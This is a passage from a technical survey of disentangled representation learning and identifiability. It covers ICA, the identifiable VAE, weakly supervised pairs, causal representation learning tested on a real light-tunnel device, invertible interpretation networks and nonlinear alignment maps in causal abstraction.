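Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 models with the same six methods, using six strengths, five seeds and two data sets. They then trained 3,600 networks to solve puzzles using the models' representations, each on up to 3.2 million new puzzles. Solvers with more disentangled representations learned faster and needed fewer examples. Most of the 360 models reconstructed their pictures well, which makes lost information a less likely explanation for the difference. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*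 (2020) repeated the test on 3DShapes with models given some help finding the factors. It confirmed the benefit, but only while the solvers had seen few puzzles.

Duan and colleagues found a similar benefit for a program that learned a task by trial and error. With the model that UDR ranked highest, the program reached a 90% success rate in about 66% fewer steps than with the lowest-ranked model. These results are fair evidence that disentanglement speeds up learning on tasks that depend on the individual factors. The earlier negative result came from a simpler task and does not contradict this.

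### New combinations of familiar factors

The puzzle solvers were trained and tested on the same kinds of pictures. Proponents also hoped that disentangled models would work on combinations they had never seen. Suppose the training pictures show squares only on the left and ovals on both sides. A model with separate coordinates for shape and position has learned "square" and "right", so it might be expected to handle a square on the right.

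Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021) by withholding some combinations of factors from the training data. They concluded that disentangled representations help with interpretability and with learning some later tasks from fewer examples, but are not enough for the harder kinds of generalization. In the slides for their 2021 talk of the same title, they reported that disentangled models did not seem to generalize any better than entangled ones. The models succeeded mostly in the easiest cases.

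Separate coordinates are not enough. The decoder computes each pixel from all the coordinates together, so even if it has learned to draw a square on the left and an oval on the right, it may not draw a proper square when it first receives "square" and "right" together. The encoder can also fail by giving the unfamiliar picture the wrong coordinates. Montero, Bowers and colleagues noted in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) that earlier results had not settled which part was at fault.

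*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) avoided the decoder by training classifiers to predict shape and size from the representations. The classifiers were accurate for every model on a random test set, but their accuracy on withheld combinations of shape and size was generally low and often no better than guessing. Each shape and size had appeared in training, so the new combinations must have caused the drop. A linear classifier did even worse, which counts against the explanation that a flexible classifier had learned an accidental link between shape and size.

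Later work has not settled whether disentanglement helps models handle new combinations of factors. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, call disentangled models' ability to do this "extremely limited". *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) objects that Montero's group tested only unsupervised models and models that represent a scene as separate objects, and considers the question open. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) also calls the relationship unclear and focuses on factors that interact, where even highly disentangled models have failed.

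### Training data with correlated factors

In all the data sets in the large experiment, the factors were independent and each value of a factor was equally common. Locatello and colleagues called this a toy scenario. In other settings, factors often vary together, as the thickness and width of Armstrong's metal blocks did.

When the true factors are correlated, a penalty on total correlation works against separating them. If thickness and width were normally distributed with equal variances and a correlation of 0.60, a representation that stored them separately would have a total correlation of −½ log₂(1 − 0.36) = 0.32 bits. One that stored their sum and difference would have a total correlation of zero, because the sum and difference would be independent. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE would therefore penalise a model for separating thickness from width but not for mixing them in this way, although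 the rest of the objective might still favour the separate factors.

Träuble and colleagues reported in 2021 that correlations between factors in the training data show up in the representations that disentanglement methods learn. The 12,600 runs were probably a favourable test for these methods, because the factors in their training data were uncorrelated.

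## Methods that recover the factors under added assumptions, and a test on a real optical device

Nobody had proved that the inductive biases of the six methods in the large experiment suited the data. Other researchers begin with an explicit assumption about the factors, or about how the factors produce the data, and prove that it makes the factors identifiable. The oldest method of this kind handles linear mixtures of the factors, and each of its extensions to neural networks needs further assumptions.

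### Independent component analysis

Linear independent component analysis (ICA), which Comon described in 1994, uses almost the same model as factor analysis, but also assumes that the factors are independent and that at most one of them is normally distributed. These assumptions fix the rotation that factor analysis leaves free.

The analysis begins by *whitening* the measurements, which means replacing them with uncorrelated combinations that each have variance 1. If the factors also have variance 1, only a rotation or reflection now separates the whitened measurements from the factors. To find the angle, the analyst needs a statistic that changes with it. One such statistic is *excess kurtosis*, which for a variable s with mean 0 and variance 1 is

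E[s⁴] − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal variable, positive for most variables with heavy tails and negative for most with light ones. A uniform variable with mean 0 and variance 1 runs from −√3 to √3. Its fourth power averages 1.8, so its excess kurtosis is 1.8 − 3 = −1.2.

Suppose two independent factors s₁ and s₂ are uniform with variance 1. Rotating the axes by an angle θ gives the coordinate s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, whose excess kurtosis is −1.2 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

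| Angle from the true axes | Two uniform factors | Two normal factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.2 | 0 |
| 30° | −0.75 | 0 |
| 45° (equal mixture) | −0.6 | 0 |

An analyst who has never seen the factors can compute the kurtosis at every angle and choose the angle where it is furthest from zero. If both factors are normal, the kurtosis is zero at every angle, so it can't be used to choose one. If only one factor is normal, the analyst can still find the other this way, and the normal factor must lie at right angles to it.

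ICA cannot determine the order, sign or scale of the factors. Varimax, applied to the scores of individual cases, also uses fourth powers, but it maximizes them. For two uniform factors it would therefore select the 45-degree mixture, where the kurtosis is −0.6. This is why Rohe and Zeng's proof for varimax requires heavy tails, whereas ICA can use any departure from normality that its statistic detects.

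### A recorded side variable

When the mixing is nonlinear, non-normal factors are not enough to make recovery possible, because the impossibility theorem gives a function f for independent factors of any distribution. But each f is built to preserve only one distribution. If the factors follow different distributions under different conditions, and someone records the condition, a mixture that looks independent under one condition may look dependent under another.

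Suppose a camera photographs an object by day and at dusk, and the object's position and size are independent and normally distributed. Both have variance 1 by day, but the variance of position rises to 4 at dusk. A representation that stores (position + size)/√2 and (position − size)/√2 has independent coordinates by day, but at dusk their correlation is 0.6. Only the unmixed coordinates, position and size, are independent in both conditions.

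Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into the iVAE, or identifiable VAE. The recorded variable u can be a time, a class label or some other measurement. The model is x = f(z) + ε, where f is any one-to-one function and the noise ε is independent of z. The factors must be independent once u is known, and each must follow a distribution of this form:

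p(zᵢ | u) = (Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)) exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u))

The k functions Tᵢⱼ describe the features of the distribution that can change, and λᵢⱼ(u) determines how they change with u. Qᵢ is a fixed function, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a normal factor whose mean and variance both change, k is 2 and the functions are z and z². For n factors, the proof requires at least nk + 1 values of u with sufficiently varied effects on the factors, so two such normal factors need at least five values.

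If these assumptions and some technical smoothness assumptions hold, any two models that fit unlimited data perfectly have the same latent variables, except for their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each one. The guarantee is weaker if the factors are normal and only their means change. For example, if the average position shifted at dusk but all variances stayed at 1, the mixed coordinates would still be independent, so their rotation would remain unknown.

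Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial data with five factors and 40 conditions of 1,000 points each. They scored it by the *mean correlation coefficient*, which is the average absolute correlation between latent variables and factors when each latent variable is paired with one factor to make that average as high as possible. The iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE did not recover the factors well. Because the data were built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the test shows that training can reach the solution when those assumptions hold, but doesn't show whether they hold for real data.

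Nobody knows the true factors behind brain scans, so the researchers could only compare the resulting causal graph with anatomy. Two of the graph's arrows did not match a direct anatomical connection, although indirect effects could explain both. The researchers also found an error in their proof and withdrew an earlier claim that the theorem covers discrete observations.

### Pairs of pictures that share some factors

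A learner may also receive pairs of pictures that differ in only some of the factors. If a shape moves sideways, x changes and y does not, but x + y and x − y both change. If only one factor is known to have changed, the learner can therefore reject the mixed representation. Neighbouring video frames of a robot arm might provide such pairs, because some joints move while others stay still.

The proof for this setting in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that the drawing process is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and that each pair differs in exactly k factors. The learner has to know k but not which factors changed. Any model that reproduces the distribution of pairs under the same constraints is then disentangled, up to the order of the factors and a separate rescaling of each.

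The proof also requires that, for every factor, two randomly chosen pairs can have that factor, and no other, constant in both. This excludes, for example, size and colour always changing together, because no pair would then distinguish them. Taken literally, it also excludes the simple case in which only one of four factors changes in each pair, because any two such pairs share at least two constant factors. Comparing more than two pairs would presumably solve this.

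Locatello and his co-authors built a practical version on the β-VAE. For each pair, their program compares the encoder's two posteriors coordinate by coordinate. Where the Kullback–Leibler divergence is small, it treats the coordinate as unchanged and averages the two posteriors, so that both pictures share one value there. The cutoff is halfway between the smallest and largest divergences in the pair, so the program can run without being given k.

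They trained 6,000 models on pairs from five data sets and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. The models trained on pairs were clearly more disentangled. They could also be ranked without labels, by their reconstruction error, which solves much of the selection problem left open by the earlier experiment. Disentanglement was better when fewer factors changed within a pair. An older method did worse when the researchers marked a pair as differing in one particular factor but other factors had changed too.

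However, the researchers constructed these pairs artificially from the known factor values of each picture, even for MPI3D, a set of photographs of a real robot arm. In an ordinary video, small camera movements or changes in the light could affect every frame, so no factor would stay exactly constant. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had analyzed related kinds of supervision, such as labels for some factors and pairs ranked by one factor, but its results for pairs require annotations of what the two pictures have in common.

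### Restrictions on the mixing

Single unlabeled pictures can be enough to recover the factors if the mixing function is not arbitrary. Horan and colleagues assumed *local isometry*, meaning that a small step of a given length in the space of factors changes the picture by the same amount wherever it starts and in whatever direction it goes. The mixed coordinates of the impossibility theorem violate this assumption because f stretches some regions more than others. Only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve all small distances, so the assumption turns the nonlinear problem into a linear one. If the factors are independent and not normal, ICA can then find the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the factors undetermined.

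Horan and colleagues used a spectral method to reconstruct the layout of the factors from the distances between neighbouring pictures, then searched that layout for directions along which the points were not normally distributed. This approach consistently found the factors in cases where ordinary autoencoders did not.

Exact isometry is a strong requirement even for images of a white square on a black background. Moving a square with 20-pixel sides one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels white and 20 black, wherever the square is. Extending the same square by one pixel on every side turns 84 pixels white, while extending a square with 5-pixel sides in the same way turns only 24 white. Position therefore meets the requirement when the size is fixed, but size does not.

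Factors can sometimes be recovered approximately even when a method's assumptions are slightly violated. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) uses results on the rigidity of materials to prove that a mixing function close to a local isometry still determines the factors up to a linear transformation and a small error. It also shows that some other guarantees fail under arbitrarily small violations of their assumptions, so a proof that needs its assumptions to hold exactly may not apply when they nearly hold.

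The restriction can also be sparsity. If each factor affects only some of the measurements, the table of slopes of the mixing function has many zeros, and mixing the factors usually fills them in. For two balls in different parts of a picture, moving each ball changes different pixels, but changing a coordinate that stored the sum of their positions would change pixels near both. The sparsity condition extends Thurstone's simple structure to nonlinear models. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) brings together several such conditions, including right angles between the effects of different factors. Its results depend on the mixing function and allow a broad range of factor distributions, so the factors need not be independent. The metal blocks would still be difficult for sparsity, because thickness, width and length all affect volume.

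### Factors that influence one another

Causal representation learning allows one factor to cause another. It usually describes the factors with a *structural causal model*, in which each factor is a function of its direct causes plus noise. The aim is to recover both the factors and the graph of arrows between them.

Many of these methods separate the factors by using *interventions*, which are changes made to one factor from outside. Suppose the brightness of a green lamp equals 0.8 times that of a red lamp plus noise. Observations alone show that the two are correlated. Raising the red lamp's brightness by 2 units also raises the green lamp's by 1.6 on average, but raising the green lamp's by 2 leaves the red lamp unchanged, so the causal arrow must run from red to green. Interventions also help to find the factors themselves, because each one changes a single part of the causal model,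 while a mixed representation would usually spread that change over several coordinates. In the pairs of pictures, the second picture likewise shows the result of an intervention on some of the factors.

Researchers had mostly tested such methods on synthetic data that followed the methods' own assumptions. Real data sets rarely come with a list of true factors. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) therefore tests these methods on a physical device whose factors the researchers could set.

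### The light tunnel

The device is a long chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarizing filters on rotating frames sit between them. A computer sets the five known factors: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs (R, G and B) and the angles of the two filters (θ₁ and θ₂). The outputs are a picture, infrared and visible light readings at three positions, the current the lamp draws, and a noisy measurement of each angle.

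The physics is simple. Apart from overexposure in the middle of the picture, pixel values are roughly proportional to the LED settings. The filters multiply the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ is a small constant for the light that leaks through even when the filters are crossed. This brightness depends only on the difference between the angles, so turning both filters by 10 degrees leaves it the same. But the filters' frames also reflect light, which produces a halo at the edge of the picture from which each angle can be inferred.

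To confirm that the pictures contain the factors, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 labelled pictures and tested it on 500 others. It predicted the five factors with an R² of 0.976 on one data set and 0.914 on another, so if the other methods failed, missing information would not be the reason.

The researchers also built a noise-free simulator that computes the sensor readings from physical formulas and draws the pictures with a small neural network. In the real tunnel, the LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second and the sensors add their own noise. For the camera, the strength of both effects depends on the filter angles, so this noise doesn't fit theories that allow only for noise added to the picture independently of the factors.

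The test covers only the step from the factors to the measurements. The researchers chose the factor values by computer, following the causal assumptions of each method, so the results cannot show whether those assumptions hold for factors in nature.

### Three methods and their scores

Contrastive causal representation learning (contrastive CRL) assumes linear causal relations with normally distributed noise, and a separate intervention on each factor. It received 60,000 pictures, 10,000 without any intervention and 10,000 for each of five interventions, each shifting the average of one factor. To turn the method's output into a causal graph, the researchers kept as many arrows as the true graph has, a number that an ordinary user would not know. They then counted the errors in the graph, with a reversed arrow as two errors.

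CITRIS learns from a sequence in which the factors change over time, using data that record which factor, if any, someone has just changed. The researchers recorded 100,000 steps in which green tended to follow red, blue tended to follow green, and the second filter moved towards or away from the first depending on the colour of the light. CITRIS assigns a group of latent variables to each factor. The result is good if each factor can be predicted well from its own group and only poorly from the others.

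| Method and score | Real tunnel | Simulator | Perfect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL: mean correlation coefficient | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Contrastive CRL: errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS: average R² from a factor's own group | 0.092 | 0.120 | 1 |
| CITRIS: highest R² from a wrong group | 0.620 | 0.636 | 0 |

These are averages over five random initializations. On the real pictures, contrastive CRL returned a very different graph each time.

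Multiview CRL compares different measurements of the same event in order to recover the factors they share. The researchers paired the pictures with three other sets of measurements. The readings of the current and of the first two light sensors depend only on the three colours, R, G and B, so those are the factors they share with the pictures. The measurement of one filter's angle shares only that angle with the pictures.

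This method recovered the colours fairly well, with an R² of about 0.81 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.88 for blue under the better settings in a search over training settings. The R² for each angle was lower, mostly between 0.3 and 0.45. This is surprising because the angle sensors measure the angles almost directly, whereas different colour settings can produce similar readings in the sensors used for the colours. The part of the model that processed the angle sensor readings worked, but the part that processed the pictures failed to recover the angles. When the researchers trained the picture-processing part with labels, it predicted the angles with an R² of 0.993.

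### Why the methods failed

Gamella and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. The data may violate an assumption of the theorem, or training may not reach the solution the theorem describes.

They attribute the failure of contrastive CRL to the data, since the method worked on the simulator. They conclude that it is highly sensitive to measurement noise, possibly because noise makes it harder to detect the effect of each intervention, which the method has to do. The drop from 0.891 to 0.285 is strong evidence that something in the real pictures makes the method fail, but weaker evidence that the cause is noise. The simulator also smooths away some fine details of the reflections at the filters' frames, and these reflections carry the information about the individual angles. Adding realistic noise to the simulated pictures would distinguish between the two explanations.

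The other two methods did about as badly on the simulator as on the real tunnel, so noise can't be the main reason for their poor results. For multiview CRL, the researchers guessed after seeing the results that the angles are hard to find without labels, whereas the colours already have separate channels in the picture. They could not explain the failure of CITRIS, which has many interacting parts. Longer training, a different number of latent variables and a fixed assignment of latent variables to factors did not help.

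To guard against their own errors, the researchers used the original code where possible, repeated synthetic experiments from the original papers, searched over settings and asked the developers of two of the methods for help. They left out the step in CITRIS's usual procedure that selects a model using the true factors, because a real user would not have them. They saw no sign in the intermediate scores that this had changed the outcome. After discussions with Locatello and others, they published corrections that clarify when different settings give different measurements and fix a statement about the R² score. The corrections do not change the finding that all three methods failed.

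The test covers one method from each of three families, and the researchers favoured methods with available code, so it does not show that the families cannot work. It also does not refute any theorem, because the theorems' guarantees assume unlimited data and perfect training. But the device is much simpler than most systems people would want to understand, and someone applying these methods to an unknown system would not have known that the answers were wrong.

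### Near-identifiability and later tests on real data

A later approach does without interventions and asks for less than exact recovery. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, separate two properties that researchers often treat as one. *Statistical identifiability* means that repeated training gives the same representation, up to a simple change such as a rotation. *Structural identifiability* means that the representation matches the true factors. Both can hold approximately. If f and f′ are the encoders from two perfectly trained models, u(x) is the list of true factors behind x, and h is an allowed change, the conditions are

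statistical: ‖f − h ∘ f′‖ ≤ ε

structural: ‖h ∘ f − u‖ ≤ ε

Each must hold for some h, and the distance is the largest that occurs, ignoring exceptions with probability zero.

They proved a bound on ε for the statistical case. Suppose that training always gives the same overall function from input to output, and that the decoder changes small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L in either direction. The hidden representations of two runs then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with

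ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ do not depend on L. The bound loosens quickly. The square root is 0 for a decoder that preserves distances exactly, 0.14 if it changes them by up to 1%, and 0.46 at 10%. If the factors are independent and not normal, nature's own mixing function is also close to an isometry, and the model reconstructs the data perfectly, ICA then recovers the factors approximately, which gives structural identifiability as well.

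The proposed method is to train an ordinary autoencoder and apply ICA to its latent variables. Nelson and colleagues tested it on three sets of computer-generated pictures and on the photographs of the robot arm in MPI3D. The table gives their modularity scores, where 1 means that each latent variable encodes only one factor.

| Method | Shapes3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
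| Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

ICA helps greatly with the generated pictures but hardly at all with the photographs, where the β-TCVAE scores higher. The researchers used the true factors to select the best models, so these are best-case results. They took the β-VAE and β-TCVAE scores from an earlier paper.

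Their other real data were microscope pictures of cells from a large screen in which biologists had disabled individual genes. Batches of these pictures differ for technical reasons, such as the microscope used. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to the representations of an existing model and trained classifiers to tell altered cells from untreated ones in unseen batches. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For the gene EIF3H, the area rose from 0.682 with the original representation to 0.724 after whitening and 0.749 after ICA. Across six genes, ICA improved on whitening alone by between 0.004 and 0.025. A random rotation after whitening gave lower scores than ICA for every gene, so the choice of axes mattered. But nobody knows the true factors of these cells, so better classification is only indirect evidence that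 ICA separated biological differences from technical ones.

### Which assumptions data can check

In the linear case, an analyst who tries ICA can see from the data that its assumptions are wrong, without knowing the factors. For example, if a ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a round field, its position has the same kurtosis in every direction, and no rotation makes the two coordinates independent. Checking for independence can't expose wrong assumptions in an unrestricted nonlinear model, because the Darmois construction produces independent coordinates from any continuous measurements.

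For the iVAE, an analyst can check whether the pictures change with the recorded variable. The proof also assumes that this variable affects the pictures only through the factors. If someone replaces the camera at dusk, the mixing function changes along with the factors, and the analyst may not be able to separate the two changes using the pictures alone. Two similar pictures also don't prove that most factors stayed exactly the same. An experimenter who controls the device can confirm that they did, and what each intervention targeted.

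Isometry is harder to check, since it concerns how the unknown factors produce the data. Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their own version of the assumption is hard to test. Where the factors are known, the assumption can be badly wrong. In the light tunnel, turning one filter by a degree when the two are parallel lowers cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) by only 0.0003. If they start 45 degrees apart, a further degree lowers it by 0.017, more than 50 times as much.

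Researchers can train a model twice and compare the results without knowing any factors. Nelson and colleagues did this with pairs of existing networks. For two versions of the language model Pythia-160M, the average mismatch was 0.219 of the width of the representation when they allowed only reordering and sign changes. They then matched the two models directly to find the best rotation, which reduced the mismatch to 0.150. ICA, applied to each model separately, reduced it to 0.202, which is a quarter of the improvement from the best rotation. For masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, ICA achieved nearly 60% of that improvement.

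In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering true concepts, and point out that nobody can measure this recovery without access to those concepts.

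## Using a second network to separate the factors inside a first

The methods described so far train a new model on the data. Understanding a network already in use requires a different approach, because a new model may use different variables, however well it separates them. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, left the existing network unchanged and trained a second network to translate its activations into separate factors.

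### A translator that loses nothing

Esser and colleagues cut the existing network at one hidden layer. The part before the cut, E, turns a picture into a list of activations z, and the part after it, G, turns z into the output. The translator T converts z into another list of the same length, T(z), and divides it into blocks. For pictures of coloured digits, one block is meant to hold the digit, another the colour, and a residual block everything else.

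T has an exact inverse, T⁻¹, so translating the activations and translating them back changes nothing: G(T⁻¹(T(z))) = G(z). The inverse also makes experiments possible. For example, an analyst can change only the colour by replacing the colour block in T(z), applying T⁻¹ and passing the result to G.

If a network stores a shape's position as x + y and x − y, a suitable translation T recovers x and y, turning (10, 2) into (6, 4). If the analyst then changes x to 7 and translates back, the activations become (11, 3), which is what the network would have computed for a shape at (7, 4). This translation is linear, but other networks may need a nonlinear one, so Esser and colleagues used a neural network for T.

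Most neural networks have no inverse. Replacing every negative number with zero, for instance, destroys information. T avoids this by splitting its input into halves h₁ and h₂ and using each half to rescale and shift the other:

h̃₁ = h₁ × s₁(h₂) + t₁(h₂)

h̃₂ = h₂ × s₂(h̃₁) + t₂(h̃₁)

Here s₁, t₁, s₂ and t₂ are small ordinary networks. If h₁ = 3, h₂ = 2, s₁(2) = 2 and t₁(2) = 1, then h̃₁ = 7. If s₂(7) = 0.5 and t₂(7) = 4, then h̃₂ = 5. To undo the step, a program that has only 7 and 5 computes s₂(7) and t₂(7) again and finds h₂ = (5 − 4) ÷ 0.5 = 2. It can then compute s₁(2) and t₁(2) and find h₁ = (7 − 1) ÷ 2 = 3. The step can be undone even if the small networks can't be inverted, as long as s₁ and s₂ never output zero. T repeats this step several times and shuffles the numbers in between, so that the split into halves keeps changing.

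### Pairs of pictures as supervision

An inverse does not determine which block holds which factor. Esser and colleagues used pairs of pictures for this, such as two pictures of the same digit in different colours. Their training assumes that every coordinate of T(z) has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It also assumes that the coordinates of the shared block correlate at 0.9 between the two pictures, and that the other blocks are unrelated. For pictures a and b that share factor F, the part of the loss that concerns b is

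Σ_{k≠F} ‖T(z_b)_k‖² + ‖T(z_b)_F − 0.9 T(z_a)_F‖² / (1 − 0.9²) − log |T′(z_b)|

The last term measures how much T stretches volumes near z_b. Without it, T could make the loss small by shrinking all activations to almost zero.

If picture a has the value 1 in a coordinate of the shared block, a value of 1 for picture b adds (1 − 0.9)² ÷ 0.19 = 0.05 to the loss, but −1 adds 19. In any other block, 1 and −1 each add 1. Training therefore moves whatever the two pictures have in common into the shared block.

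Collecting enough pairs can be laborious, so Esser and colleagues also offered a way to generate them from two sketches that the user supplies, for example one with round curves and one with angular ones. A style-transfer program redraws every training picture in both styles, producing pairs that differ in roundness. The "roundness" block then represents whatever the program changed, which might include texture as well as outline.

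Esser and colleagues set the size of each block by how strongly the activations of paired pictures correlate. For an autoencoder trained on coloured digits, they assigned 12 of the 64 coordinates to the digit and 19 to the colour. For a classifier trained to recognize the digits, they assigned 22 to the digit and 11 to the colour. This fits the two tasks, because the autoencoder has to reproduce the colour and the classifier can ignore it.

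T can also train without pairs, but then it only makes the coordinates independent and normally distributed, which leaves their rotation as arbitrary as in factor analysis. Esser and colleagues suggest working out what the coordinates mean after training. In photographs of celebrities, they found a direction for beards by averaging over pictures with and without beards. Moving along it also changed the person's apparent gender in three of four examples, because beards and gender are strongly correlated in the data. *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) applied the same kind of translator to a sentence autoencoder, and it also separated groups of meanings better with supervision than without.

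### Swapped blocks and random walks

Esser and colleagues tested the translator on autoencoders by swapping blocks between pictures. With animal faces, the decoded pictures showed the species from one photograph and the direction of gaze from the other. With fashion photographs, they combined one person's clothes with another's pose. These results look convincing, but like the latent traversals of the β-VAE, they are selected pictures without a score.

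The tests on classifiers show more about why a network gives its answers. Esser and colleagues tested a digit classifier with an accuracy of about 97% by changing one block at a time in small random steps, translating each result back and passing it to G. Changing the digit block made the prediction jump from one digit to another, while changing the colour block had almost no effect. They repeated the test on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, after training it to classify animals. Its answers hardly depended on how grey the picture was but often changed with roundness, so it appears to rely partly on the shape of contours.

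The digit classifier's colour block has 11 coordinates, so that layer still contains information about colour, although the rest of the network barely uses it. Decoding alone would have shown only that the information is there. Later the same year, *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) used invertible networks to recover what a network's representation leaves out.

### A translator larger than the network

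One objection is that the explanation now contains another nonlinear network, which also needs explaining. With the settings Esser and colleagues list, the translator for the digit classifier's 64 activations has at least 1.6 million weights, while the part of the classifier that takes those activations as input is a single linear layer with 640 weights. For ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, the translator has at least 100 million.

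The translator might also add structure that the original network lacks. Suppose E only scrambled the pixels without losing any information. A sufficiently flexible T could unscramble them, recognize the digit and put the result in the digit block. The analyst would then wrongly attribute the separation to E.

### Alignment maps

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem for *causal abstraction*, a way of testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The analyst looks for an *alignment map*, φ, which converts a layer's activations into blocks, one for each intermediate result of the algorithm. Like T, φ is invertible and leaves the network unchanged.

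In one task, the network receives four objects and must output whether the left pair and the right pair agree, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm under test first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose both pairs match in input A and neither matches in input B. The correct output is "yes" for both inputs. But if the algorithm runs on A with its left result replaced by the one from B, it compares "no match" with "match" and outputs "no".

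To run the same test on the network, the analyst applies φ to the activations for A and B, copies the left block from B into A, applies φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Training adjusts φ to raise this percentage, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect alignment map exists for any algorithm and any network under five conditions:

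- The possible inputs can be counted, as texts and digital pictures can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The argument relies mainly on the second and third conditions. If every input has its own activations, those activations identify the input, so a flexible enough φ can compute what the algorithm would do with it. After an exchange of blocks, φ⁻¹ must return activations that make the network give the required answer, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

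These conditions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, the second almost surely holds for transformers with random starting weights. The third can fail for language models in theory, but they cite evidence that it rarely does in practice. However, the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn φ from limited data. Sutter and colleagues compare the map in their proof to extreme overfitting, because it requires complete knowledge of the network and its activations.

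### Alignment with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether such maps can be learned, using a network with three layers of 16 units on the task with two pairs. Linear maps aligned the network well with the algorithm in the early layers but much less well in the third, so an analyst would conclude that the intermediate results are in the early layers. Nonlinear maps gave nearly perfect alignment in every layer. The most complex maps reached more than 80% alignment even in a network with random weights.

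They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. In one test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate result records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse.

Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. They also aligned it with the two smaller models after training, though less accurately. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

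A language model with random weights has not learned who receives the mango, so the alignment map must have supplied the solution. For the task with two pairs, however, no map did much better than 50% on an algorithm that simply copies the first object into its intermediate result. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their learned maps, which could not fit every algorithm even though the theorem covers maps of any complexity.

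The results apply only partly to T, the translator of Esser and colleagues. An alignment map is trained on the network's final answers, so training can adjust the map until the network gives the required answers. T is trained only on activations and pairs of pictures, never on the output of G. It therefore could not have been fitted to make the digit classifier look insensitive to colour, so the classifier's response is real evidence about G.

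A clean digit block is much weaker evidence about E, since T could probably have found one in scrambled pixels too. Esser and colleagues tested only trained networks, and applying the same procedure to an untrained E would show how much T contributes. The conclusion about colour also depends on how completely T separated it. If some information about colour remained in the residual block, the classifier could use it without the test detecting this.

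### Restricting the map

Restricting φ to linear maps prevents it from solving much of a task on its own. Sparse autoencoders, for example, describe activations as weighted sums of directions. But a linear map can miss information the network has. If a network stored a rectangle's width and area, the height would be area divided by width, and no weighted sum of the two gives that for every rectangle. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found nonlinear encodings in real networks.

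The linear restriction is thus an inductive bias, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Researchers had faced the same question about *probes*, small classifiers that decode a quantity from activations. They tried measuring how much a probe can memorize and penalizing its complexity, but never agreed on an answer. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because the maps' accuracy tracked the model's learning, though they admit they cannot justify this preference formally. Even linear maps sometimes had higher accuracy than the network had on the task.

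Testing the map on new cases is a better safeguard. The nonlinear map for the mango task did poorly when the training and test sentences contained different names. If it had captured a general mechanism for tracking names, it should have worked with any of them. Testing it on unseen sentences with familiar names did not expose the problem, so the test cases must differ from the training cases in a way that matters to the algorithm. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network also helps, by showing how much accuracy the map can achieve without anything the network has learned.

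A third possibility is to restrict the map by theory. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using established linguistic structures, such as rules of pronunciation and syntax, to decide which variables to look for. This resembles Armstrong's advice to factor analysts to write down their theory in advance, and it has the same weakness, since a network may process language in ways no linguist has described. The choice of restriction also matters for many other interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, which Geiger (2025) describes as forms of causal abstraction.

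### Is it nonlinearity or size that makes a model opaque?

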